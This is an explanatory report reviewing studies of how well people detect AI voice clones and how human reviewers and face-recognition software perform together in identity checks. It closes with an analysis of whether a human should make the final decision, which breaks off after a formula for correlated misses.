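Some voice-cloning programs read typed text aloud, and others convert a live speaker's voice into the cloned one. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who has tested clones on listeners, says in Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that making the clones took "minimal expertise, only a few minutes of voice recordings, and almost no money".

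Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using two of each person's recordings. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without telling them that some of the voices were AI-generated, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time.

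That figure means little without the results for genuine voices. The table's first column gives the median listener's rate of "same person" answers. The second gives the share of all answers that were "same person" in Tang and Groh's experiment, which used a different cloning tool.

| What listeners heard | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
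| A genuine recording and a clone of the same speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Genuine recordings of two similar speakers | 11% | 26% |

In both experiments, listeners accepted clones somewhat less often than genuine recordings but far more often than another person's voice. Barrington and colleagues found that 59% of listeners accepted every genuine pair they heard, while 27% accepted every pair that included a clone.

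Differences in how the genuine pairs were recorded probably explain much of the difference between the columns. Barrington and colleagues used speakers who had recorded all their clips for one collection through the same web application, perhaps in a single sitting. Tang and Groh used clips from separate interviews and podcasts, which is closer to comparing a call with a recording on file. They emphasise that listeners judged a clone and its original to be different people in 41% of answers. But listeners also judged 31% of genuine pairs to be different people, so most of the clone rejections may reflect the ordinary difficulty of matching voices.

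The last two rows matter most for fraud. Using a clone instead of a similar-sounding accomplice would raise a fraudster's chance of passing from 11% to 83% by one set of figures, and from 26% to 59% by the other. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports that, in experiments with cloned voices, differences in accent biased people's decisions about whether two recordings came from the same person. A clone that loses some of its target's regional accent may therefore fail, even if it is otherwise very close.

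### Does it sound like a real person?

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 listeners and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.7.

Listeners did even worse in experiments by London researchers (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*). In the first, 50 British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones of the same people. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, and their d′ was only 0.10. In a second experiment, the figures were 70% and 72%.

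Lavan and colleagues tested whether voices show the same hyperrealism effect as some StyleGAN faces. They found no effect overall, although listeners rated a few clones as more realistic than the people they imitated. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, real and cloned. This made the comparison fair, but may have removed signs of a real speaker that a listener would hear on an ordinary call.

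Judgements of real voices also depend on which fakes people hear alongside them. In another experiment, Lavan and colleagues mixed the same 40 real recordings with generic AI voices, which do not imitate a specific person and were easier to spot. Listeners judged 81% of the real voices to be human, compared with 62% when the fakes were clones. They must therefore have been comparing each voice with the others they heard.

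The largest study of 2026, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed an online game in which 1,768 people judged real recordings and speech from 138 AI systems. They caught about the same share of fakes as players of a similar game in 2021, but accepted fewer real voices. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

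The first part of that conclusion is doubtful. If players had only become more suspicious, with their sensitivity (d′) unchanged since 2021, they would have caught more fakes than before, roughly 80%. They caught 71.2%, so they had also become worse at telling real voices from fake ones. The second part may be true of the game but not of daily life. Better fakes could have made players doubt the real voices they heard alongside them, as the clones did in London. Some of the real recordings also differed between the two years.

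The table compares results for AI voices in general with results for clones. The d′ values are rough calculations from average rates, except those for Lavan and colleagues.

| Experiment | AI voices caught | Real voices accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.2 |
| Online game, 2026 (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.7 |
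| Lavan and colleagues, clones, first experiment | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, second experiment | 30% | 72% | 0.1 |
| Spanish listeners, Spanish interviews | 71.1% | 77.5% | 1.3 |
| Spanish listeners, Spanish audiobooks | 51.4% | 62.6% | 0.4 |

The average for the 2026 game includes fakes from many older systems. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which fraudsters can easily get access to.

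The last two rows come from López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*. They cloned the voices of people reading audiobooks and celebrities giving interviews, then tested 28 Spanish speakers, nearly all of whom knew no Japanese. Accuracy was 74.5% for Spanish interviews, 57.5% for Spanish audiobooks, 57.7% for Japanese interviews and 52.7% for Japanese audiobooks. Interviews contain hesitations and unfinished words, which López-Jareño and colleagues expected to be hard to clone. Everyone heard the audiobooks first, so practice may also have helped with the interviews.

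San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, added 26 Japanese speakers and found that people did better in their own language. Overall accuracy was 59%. A bank agent who takes calls in a second language may therefore be worse at both recognising a customer and noticing a clone.

### Right person, wrong sort of voice

A clone can sound like the right person and still sound artificial, because listeners use different comparisons to judge who is speaking and whether the voice is real. To decide who is speaking, they compare the voice with another recording or a memory, and attend to features that distinguish the speaker, such as pitch and accent. To decide whether the voice is real, they compare it with human speech in general. Listeners in a study by San Segundo and colleagues mentioned rhythm, pauses, breathing and laughter. Software can copy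 a woman's pitch and accent very well but put her pauses in odd places.

Experiments by Barrington and colleagues suggest that cloned voices fairly often pass as the right person but can still be recognised as AI-generated. One group of listeners accepted clones as the right person about 80% of the time, while another recognised about 61% of clones as AI-generated. These figures add up to well over 100%, so some clones must have been both accepted by the first group and detected by the second.

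Conversely, Tang and Groh point out that a clone may be indistinguishable from a real recording and still not sound like its target. It might have natural breaths and hesitations but a slightly lower pitch or a different accent. The evidence for this is less direct, because they did not ask their listeners whether the clones sounded artificial.

In experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners were more likely to say that two voices belonged to the same person when the clips were longer, in an analysis that combined genuine and cloned pairs. They were also better at telling real voices from AI ones when the clips were longer. A long call may therefore strengthen a listener's impression that the caller is who they claim to be, while also giving the listener more chances to notice that the voice is fake.

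### A stranger calls the help desk

A help-desk worker who has never heard the employee's voice cannot tell whether a clone resembles it. The fraudster may not need a clone, since any believable voice of roughly the right age and sex will do. The worker can only judge whether the caller sounds like a real person, and a human impostor using no software would pass that test.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this situation. The researchers wrote the opening lines of four scam calls, about banking, tax, a lottery and a prize, and had human speakers and generic AI voices deliver them in a calm or an urgent tone. The 22 participants correctly told human from AI 37.5% of the time. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotional expression, but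 the scripts for both kinds of voice included the same "uh" and "um".

This experiment was very small, and only two people recorded the human clips, so the low score may owe a lot to how those two read a script. Larger experiments give more reliable figures. Suppose a help desk takes 1,000 calls, ten of them from fraudsters using clones, and the staff judge voices as well as the listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues. They would catch six of the ten clones and doubt about 320 genuine callers. If the help desk could doubt no more than 5% of genuine callers, staff with the same d′ would catch about two of the ten clones.

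In an earlier version of their paper, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. They based this partly on a follow-up in which 30 people judged new clips. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also recommend ignoring background noise, because listeners often mentioned it as a clue but it had no significant effect on their accuracy.

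Asking questions takes little effort and would certainly defeat a recording. It may do less against software that converts a live speaker's voice, because the pauses and hesitations then come from a real person thinking about the answer. The experiments used clones generated from text rather than from live speech.

A bank with a recording of an earlier call can also have an agent compare the voices by ear. Based on Tang and Groh's figures, the agent would accept 59% of clones and reject 31% of genuine customers. Few banks would tolerate either error rate, so the comparison could at most add a little to other evidence.

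### A voice the listener knows

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in the voice of President Biden, telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the call. Paul Carpenter, a magician, made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs software that cost as little as $5 a month. The authorities later fined Kramer $6 million and Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, $1 million.

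Nearly everyone who picked up the phone must have heard Biden speak before, so they could judge whether the voice sounded like him as well as how good its quality was. Nobody knows how many believed the call. The message lasted about 40 seconds, much longer than most clips in experiments, but it was a recording, so listeners could not ask questions. The request was the strangest part, since presidents do not usually ask their own supporters to stay at home. A voter could have doubted the call for that reason alone, however good the voice was.

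Experiments disagree about whether knowing a voice helps people spot a clone of it:

- López-Jareño and colleagues asked their Spanish listeners whether they knew each Spanish celebrity's voice. Accuracy was 76.7% for voices they knew and 73.9% for the others, which was not a significant difference.
- Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, describe a study by Barnekow and colleagues in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew. They recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time.
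- López-Jareño and colleagues also cite a survey of 200 people, in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones.

The first result comes from only 28 listeners and the second concerns a single professor, so neither rules out a benefit from knowing the voice. But they make it risky to assume that a finance clerk is safe because they know the director's voice.

Familiarity with a voice may help less against clones than against human mimics, for two reasons. People who know a voice are better at rejecting other speakers, but a clone is built to lack the differences that give another speaker away. They have also heard the person speak with a cold and over a poor phone line, so they can easily explain away something odd, as people may have done with generated pictures of celebrities familiar to them.

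Lavan and colleagues mention related work on how warm and competent cloned voices sound. Strangers rated clones more favourably than real recordings, but people who knew the speaker did so only if they thought the clone sounded like the speaker. Someone who knows the director well might therefore notice a poor clone that a new employee would accept.

### A relative in distress

Fraudsters sometimes phone a parent in the voice of a son or daughter and claim to have been arrested or hurt. The parent knows the voice very well but has probably rarely heard it in distress. In *Familiarity and task context*, the accuracy of listeners who knew the speakers fell from 81.2% to 71.6% when the speech was highly expressive, and their d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.1. They did hardly better than strangers did with calm speech. Sobbing also provides an explanation for any flaws in the imitation, because the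 parent doesn't expect a sobbing voice to sound normal.

These were genuine recordings, and the listeners themselves had nothing to fear. In a laboratory study, Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge voice clones of newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, which did not generally make them less accurate. Accuracy even improved when the clips played over related news footage. But a parent who thinks a child is in danger is under much greater strain and isn't listening for signs of AI. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool when nobody has drawn their attention to the voice.

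The parent knows things a bank agent doesn't, such as where the child is supposed to be that day. That knowledge helps only if the parent is calm enough to use it, for example by hanging up and ringing the child's own number.

### Training and warnings

Training has helped people much less with voices than with StyleGAN faces. In an early experiment reported in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners caught 73% of speech deepfakes, and hearing examples first improved their results only slightly.

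Yang and colleagues gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of training with recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Their d′ for telling human from AI speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, not a significant improvement. The training did change which answer they favoured. Yang and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed that two-thirds of the training recordings were AI and become readier to answer "AI".

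Practice with feedback may help a little more. In the game that Müller and Choong analysed, players learned after each clip whether they were right. Accuracy was 67% in their first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, with no further improvement after about 20 rounds. Many people had stopped playing by then, and those who continued may have been better from the start.

Warnings and labels look no more effective. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording they thought were synthetic. The researchers varied the instructions, the listeners' emotional state and the labels giving the recording's origin. None of these had an overall effect on accuracy, and people did worse than chance on entirely synthetic recordings.

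Yet the same people gave different quality ratings to real and synthetic speech, so they seem to have heard some difference without recognising it as a sign of synthetic speech. Similarly, Yang and colleagues recorded listeners' brain activity and found that, after training, it differed between human and AI speech, although the listeners' answers had barely improved. Training that taught people to interpret such differences might work better, as it did for StyleGAN faces.

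Until such training exists, telling staff to listen for clones will probably make them more suspicious of every caller without making them better at spotting the false ones. Staff don't need to hear the difference if they are instead told to follow a set procedure for every request for a new password, such as calling the employee back.

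## A person and a machine checking together

At many airports, software compares a traveller's face with the passport photo, and an officer steps in only when something seems wrong. Passport offices and police forces use the same kind of software, called automated face recognition, to search their records. On clear photographs, the best programs are more accurate than nearly everyone. They still make mistakes, and Kokje and colleagues mention programs that have matched people of different races or sexes. A person is usually kept involved to catch such mistakes.

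### How the software decides

The software first finds the face in each image. A neural network then turns each face into a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). During training, the network learns to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people.

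To compare two faces, the software treats each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions and measures the angle between the arrows. The similarity score is the cosine of this angle, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. The software declares a match if the score reaches a threshold, which was 0.40 for the program that Carragher and Hancock used. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but rejects more genuine people. Programs have different scales, so a score of 0.35 can be a match in one and a mismatch in another.

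In NIST's 2014 tests, cited in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, the leading face recognition programs searched 1.6 million police photographs and put the right person among their top ten candidates 80% to 97% of the time. Accuracy has improved greatly since then. The program that Carragher and Hancock used correctly classified all 168 pairs in a test on which people average about 75%.

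Some programs are less accurate. Kokje and colleagues used a freely available one that was 92.9% accurate on fairly easy pairs. Of its 14 errors, 11 involved Arab faces, which made up only half the pairs.

People can work with such software in three ways. They can oversee its decisions and correct them. They can see its answer and then decide. Or they can judge independently, without seeing its answer, and a formula combines the two verdicts.

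### The officer behind the gate

At an electronic passport gate, the software decides, while an officer oversees it and takes over when it finds no match. Carragher and Hancock cite the European border agency's 2015 limits, which require gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and refuse fewer than 5% of genuine travellers.

Suppose 100,000 travellers, 100 of them impostors, use gates that only just meet these limits. Suppose also that the officers make errors at the rates measured in Sydney, accepting 14% of impostors and refusing 6% of genuine travellers.

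| Who decides | Impostors who pass (of 100) | Genuine travellers refused (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 14 | 5,994 |
| Gates alone | Fewer than 1 | 4,995 |
| Gates, then officers for everyone the gates refuse | 14 | About 300 |

The officers mainly help genuine travellers the gates wrongly refused, but they also let in 14 impostors the gates had stopped. To catch an impostor the gates had missed, the officers would have to check the roughly 95,000 people who passed, and at this rate they would find at most one impostor per million travellers.

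The real figures would differ. Impostors who choose a lookalike's passport probably get through a gate more often than one time in 1,000. The genuine travellers a gate rejects may have unusually poor or old photos, which officers also find difficult to match. An officer who knows that the gate found no match may become more suspicious, which would stop more impostors but delay more genuine travellers.

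### Choosing from a shortlist

To check whether an applicant already has a passport under another name, a passport office uses software to find the most similar faces in its records, and staff decide whether one of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested this at the Australian Passport Office, using real application photos. Staff saw an applicant's photo above eight faces that the software had picked from more than a million. Half the lists included an earlier photo of the applicant. For adults, this photo was nearly ten years old on average. Staff had 18 seconds per list.

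The 24 reviewers, who check such lists as part of their job, judged 48.1% of the lists correctly. A group of 48 untrained people scored 47.6%, and seven facial examiners scored 69.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, because half the lists contained no duplicate.

These errors offset much of the software's accuracy. In the 2014 tests, the program placed the right person in its top eight about 90% of the time. Carragher and Hancock report that when a list included the applicant, participants picked them out 45% of the time. Together, these rates suggest that the program and its users would find only about 40% of duplicates. This figure is rough because the 90% comes from police photographs.

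A powerful search makes the reviewer's job harder. Among a million faces, software can find strangers who resemble the applicant far more closely than the paired faces in most experiments resemble each other. Duplicates are also much rarer in real work than in this test. Reviewers checked about 60 lists a day, and one estimate was that one in 400 applications was fraudulent. A reviewer would therefore see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, and not all of those applicants would have an earlier photo on file.

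Choosing the right staff helps. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 76% on this kind of test, compared with 46% for students. The super-recognisers did not differ significantly from the examiners, though both groups were very small.

The layout of the list may also matter. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) imitated a system used by Italian police that returns 50 candidates. Their 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in the list. They were right 67% of the time when the candidates appeared in a grid, 57% when they appeared one at a time and 56% in columns of four. The grid helped mainly by reducing false identifications when the person was not in the list. Participants could bring the original face back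 for comparison, but the task still depended partly on memory, so the result may not apply to staff who can see both pictures throughout.

Naser and colleagues also showed some participants the software's similarity percentages, which had no significant effect on accuracy. But *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) found that such numbers can change how alike two faces seem. Its 149 participants compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates, one of whom had a high confidence score. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, but participants rated the candidate with the high score as looking most like the criminal. A misleading score may influence people more in a list of three than in a list of 50.

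### Overruling a machine that is right

In the experiments by Carragher and Hancock, adults recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with advice. Below each of the later pairs was either "Computer says same" or "Computer says different". The real program had made no errors on these faces, so the researchers reversed its answer on a few pairs that were difficult for it. They told participants exactly how accurate the advice was and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

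In the first experiment, advice that was 97.6% accurate raised the average score of 53 participants from 75.5% to 83.5%, and their sensitivity (d′) from 1.67 to 2.34. They would have scored much higher if they had always followed the advice.

Participants rejected the machine's correct advice far more often than they corrected its mistakes. The machine was wrong on only two of the 84 pairs. Participants' average score of 83.5% means about 70 correct pairs, so the average participant must have rejected between 12 and 14 correct answers while fixing at most two errors. Researchers call this under-use of a reliable aid.

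People can still make mistakes when the machine's advice is always right. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes two experiments in which 110 Londoners judged 160 pairs of men's faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed two different men. Participants judged each pair alone, saw a face recognition program's answer and then judged the pair again. The program was right about every pair, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Their accuracy improved after they saw its answers, but nobody reached 100%.

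Participants may have trusted what they saw over the computer's advice because they had a reason for their answer, such as two obviously different noses, and the computer gave none. General distrust of AI doesn't seem to be the explanation, since participants' answers to a questionnaire about trust in AI were unrelated to how much they followed the advice.

People who are good at matching faces also tend to do best with help. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants who scored highly with advice had usually scored highly without it. The evidence is mixed on whether better matchers also gain more from help. Carragher and Hancock found no significant link between people's initial ability and their improvement, but better participants in the London experiment achieved more of the improvement available to them.

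### Following a machine that is wrong

The opposite error is over-reliance, in which people accept wrong advice they would have rejected if judging the faces alone. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) put labels such as "same" or "different" on pairs of faces and found in three experiments that wrong labels made people less accurate. Kokje and colleagues add that the labels influenced people even when they were told to ignore them.

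Kokje and colleagues found that people did 19.3% worse when the advice was wrong in one experiment and 29.2% worse in another. Over-reliance may not explain the whole drop, because a real program had misjudged these pairs, and they may have been harder for people too.

Carragher and Hancock avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same pairs with and without wrong advice. In one experiment, the computer was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Accuracy on these pairs still fell. Participants could have scored almost 100% by correcting these obvious errors and accepting everything else, but they averaged 82.9%, below the 90.5% accuracy of the advice alone. Another group, whose computer was wrong about the hardest pairs, did just as well. This is fairly strong evidence that people can't be relied on to catch a machine's obvious mistakes.

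People don't follow advice blindly, however. When the computer was right only 54.8% of the time, participants did about as well as they had alone, even if nobody had told them how inaccurate it was, presumably because they noticed that it was often wrong. An overseer at a passport gate has few chances to notice errors, because the gate is nearly always right.

Long experience with a good system may even increase over-reliance. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had seen a series of correct labels, with feedback, made more errors when wrong labels appeared. Poor visibility may also increase over-reliance. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that people relied more on the software's answer when the faces were masked.

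People seem to treat the computer's answer as one more clue, which moves them partway towards that answer whether it is right or wrong. The same person can therefore both under-use the software and over-rely on it. Telling staff to trust it more would make them reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. With software that is right 98% of the time, overall accuracy would rise, but staff would become less useful as a safeguard.

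### Showing how sure the software is

People might trust the software more selectively if they could tell when its result was uncertain, so some researchers have shown them the similarity score. In the London experiments, one group saw only the score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were nearly equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatching ones, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to say "same person". Their confidence also rose by a similar amount for every pair, while those who saw the score changed their confidence less when the result was uncertain. A border agency would prefer the score for both reasons.

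Showing the score beside the verdict seems less useful. Kokje and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, didn't help when the verdict was wrong, and made people more certain of their answers. Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit.

Telling people how accurate a system is overall doesn't seem to help either. Kokje and colleagues gave participants advice from the same program, described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Performance did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants beat the program in each condition, but 30 also beat it with no advice, so the advice probably contributed little to most of these successes.

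People could also commit to an answer before they see the software's. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence from other fields that this reduces over-reliance. Answering first may do little to stop people from under-using the software, since the Londoners did so and still rejected correct advice.

### Averaging two verdicts

A formula can combine the person's and the software's verdicts so that neither alone decides the result. In the invented example below, both score each pair from 0 (certainly different) to 100 (certainly the same), and an average above 50 counts as a match.

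| Pair | Correct answer | Person | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One man, photos ten years apart | Same | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Two brothers | Different | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| One woman, recent photos | Same | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Two strangers | Different | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Identical twins | Different | 80 | 90 | 85 |

The person is wrong about the man and the twins, and the software is wrong about the brothers and the twins. Each gets three pairs right, but averaging their scores gets four right. The average is right about the man and the brothers because, in both cases, the wrong score was less extreme than the right one. If the person had given the man's photos a score of 10, the average would have been 45, which is also wrong. Averaging can't help with the twins because both scores are wrong.

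For two judges whose errors are unrelated, the sensitivity of the average is:

combined d′ = (first d′ + second d′) ÷ √2

Averaging the scores of two judges who each have a d′ of 2 gives a combined d′ of about 2.8, which raises accuracy on an even mix of cases from 84% to 92%. But if one judge has a d′ of 3 and the other a d′ of 1, averaging their scores also gives about 2.8, slightly worse than the better judge alone. The gain shrinks if the judges tend to make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, two judges with a d′ of 2 reach only 2.3 together.

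The formula also shows how much accuracy suffers when people make the final decision. In the first experiment by Carragher and Hancock, people working alone had a d′ of 1.67, and the software that advised them had a d′ of 3.96. If their errors had been unrelated, a simple average of their judgements would have had a d′ of about 4.0. That is about the same as the software alone, but far better than the 2.34 people achieved when they saw its advice and decided for themselves.

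### Examiners and software

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of averaging, reported in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They chose 20 pairs of photographs that had been very difficult for people and older software. Professionals and super-recognisers had three months to judge the pairs with their usual tools or ordinary image software, while students did the test in one session. Everyone rated each pair on a seven-point scale.

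The table gives each group's median score. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 facial reviewers, trained for quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
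| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Software from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Software from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Two programs from 2017 | 0.85 and 0.96 |
| One facial examiner averaged with the best program | 1.0 |

An examiner combined with the best program did better than two examiners combined. Groups of people could also reach a median of 1.0, but only with four examiners or three super-recognisers. Ten students together reached only 0.88. The test used just 20 pairs, so a score of 1.0 doesn't mean that a combination never fails. Software has also improved a great deal since 2017.

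As software improves, fewer people can make its results more accurate. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tested 73 people, including examiners and students, by averaging each person's ratings with those of a program that scored 0.947 on 84 pairs. Averaging generally helped if the person's score was no more than 0.092 below the program's, so someone who scored 0.855 could still contribute. People who scored lower mostly made the result worse.

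The researchers then averaged a person's judgments with the program's only if that person fell within this margin, and otherwise used the program's alone. The mean score was 0.969, higher than the program's. This may be slightly too high, because they set the margin using the same people whose results they then reported. An agency would have to test its staff before applying the rule, and repeat the test whenever it bought better software.

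Combining scores would also require staff to rate each pair before seeing the software's answer, and their rating would no longer settle the case. Carragher and Hancock add that staff would still need a way to flag an obvious error, such as a match between a man and a woman.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

An agency could instead let the software decide the clear cases and ask a person about the rest. Kokje and colleagues found that the program's wrong answers tended to have scores close to its threshold. They suggest sending such cases to people, but they did not test the idea.

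*Man vs Machine* (EINSTEIN Consortium, 2026), a summary from a European research project on border checks, makes a similar argument about detecting morphs. It reports that software and examiners together can outperform either alone, and that examiners contribute most when the software's result is uncertain. It gives no figures for the combination, so the size of the gain is unclear.

The main advantage is that people would compare far fewer faces. A bank that received 10,000 selfies and sent staff only the 2% nearest the threshold would need people to judge just 200. That is few enough for facial examiners, who do best when they have time. Impostors would also make up a larger share of these cases than of all the selfies, which might make staff less inclined to expect a match.

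The arrangement works only if people can judge the cases that are difficult for the software. It also assumes that the software gives low confidence scores when it is wrong, because a mistake with a high score would never reach a person.

### Do people and machines miss the same faces?

People and software make some of the same mistakes, which limits how well a person can catch the software's errors. Carragher and Hancock compared people's accuracy on each pair of faces with the software's similarity score. When the photos showed the same person, people were more accurate on pairs the software scored as more alike, with a correlation of 0.56. When the photos showed different people, they were less accurate on such pairs, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.27. People are therefore more likely to share the software's difficulty in matching a genuine traveller to an old photo than its difficulty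 in rejecting a lookalike.

People and software only partly agree on which pairs of faces are hard to judge. People judged some pairs near the software's match threshold correctly more than 90% of the time, but were wrong more than half the time on some pairs that were easy for the software. In the London research, different groups of people agreed closely about which faces looked alike, with correlations of about 0.9, but their judgments had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the software's for matching pairs.

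The 2018 test of examiners also suggests that software makes different mistakes from people. Averaging an examiner's judgments with those of a program that scored 0.76 or 0.85 worked about as well as averaging the judgments of two examiners, even though a typical examiner scored 0.93. A less accurate program would be unlikely to help as much as a second examiner unless its mistakes were less like the first examiner's.

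Ethnicity may be one source of shared errors. People tend to be worse at matching faces of other ethnicities, and the program that Kokje and colleagues used made most of its errors on Arab faces. A white officer and such a program may therefore both be least reliable on Arab faces. Any overlap depends on both the officer and the program, so an agency would have to test them together on faces like those of its travellers.

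### When the picture is forged

Much of this independence disappears if the forgery resembles the person. Both the software and the clerk match a convincing generated selfie of a bank customer to the customer's licence. In the scoring example, they might give it 80 and 90, for an average of 85. Neither has misjudged the likeness, so averaging their scores cannot expose the fraud.

Sending only doubtful cases to people could make this worse. A good forgery would score well above the threshold, so the software would accept it and no clerk would look at it. A morph might score closer to the threshold, because it only partly resembles each of the people blended into it, so a clerk might see it. But people who don't suspect a morph often accept it.

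A bank or border agency therefore needs to judge separately whether an image or video is genuine. People and software may complement each other better at this task. Software can more easily detect some videos that fool people, while people outperformed software on short videos in the study that Science News described. A bank could run a forgery detector on every selfie and video and send suspicious ones to a person, even when the faces have a very high similarity score.

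## Whether a human look should be the last safeguard

Many organisations end an identity check with a person because they think that forgeries can fool software, that a person makes different mistakes from software, and that the person has time to look and authority to refuse. If they are right, it seems sensible to give the person the final decision.

### The case for a human fallback

Forgeries do fool software. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, C and Ramachandra (2026) tested publicly available AI models on generated ID cards of a kind the models had not seen. Even the best accepted more than a quarter at settings meant for secure use. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the US guidelines on proving identity online, allow document-inspection software to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents.

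A human check can be a useful fallback even if people are worse than the software overall, as long as they catch some of the forgeries it misses. People often are worse. At the false-alarm rate that let a leading detector catch 72% of morphs, professionals would have caught about 5%. The case for a human check therefore depends largely on whether people make different mistakes from the software.

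Software and human clerks often make the same mistakes with AI forgeries, because a convincing fake selfie looks like the customer to both. A clerk who has already seen the software's answer also tends to move towards it.

People may still notice problems other than forgery, however. Suppose a fraudster forces an elderly man to open an account by video. His face, his licence and the video are all genuine, so a forgery detector has nothing to find, but a clerk might notice that he keeps glancing at someone off screen. NIST requires staff who handle exceptional cases to learn signs of distress, confusion and coercion. The chance of spotting such signs is probably the best reason to keep a person on the call, though experiments on matching faces and voices don't show how often people notice them.

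People who check identities often lack time and authority. Passport officers may have only seconds for each traveller, and the Arup employee would have had to refuse someone who looked like his chief financial officer. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, overseers of AI in general also need enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to question a system. An employer can fix much of this by allowing more time and promising not to punish anyone who delays a genuine director. But employees with the authority to refuse can usually also accept, which gives fraudsters a reason to bribe them. NIST therefore requires controls against collusion by staff who can intervene in decisions.

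A person who has time and authority, and who makes different mistakes from the software, should not necessarily have the last word. Suppose software and a clerk each miss 20% of forgeries and refuse 5% of genuine applicants, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Forgeries accepted | Genuine applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both must accept the applicant | 4% | About 10% |
| The clerk decides every case, whatever the software says | 20% | 5% |
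| The clerk reviews only the software's refusals and can reverse them | 36% | 0.25% |

In the last row, the software accepts 20 of every 100 forgeries, and the clerk then lets through 16 of the other 80. As with the officers behind the passport gates, this human fallback makes the check less secure than the software alone. The clerk is a safeguard against fraud only if they can refuse people the software accepts but can't overrule its refusals.

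The software will refuse some genuine people, which is a good reason to have a person available to help them. For example, if a search of existing customers finds a similar face under another name, NIST requires a person to review the result before the provider turns the applicant away, since the applicant and the existing customer might be twins. But the reviewer could ask for new evidence, such as a code sent to the applicant's registered address, instead of looking again at the picture that caused the problem.

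### When the same forgery fools both checks

The 4% in the table comes from multiplying 20% by 20%. The software misses 20 forgeries in 100, and the clerk catches 16 of those 20. This assumes the forgeries that fooled the software are no harder for the clerk to spot than the rest. If the same 20 fool both, all 20 get through.

For two checks with the same miss rate *m*, whose misses have a correlation of *r*, the share of forgeries that both miss is:

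missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

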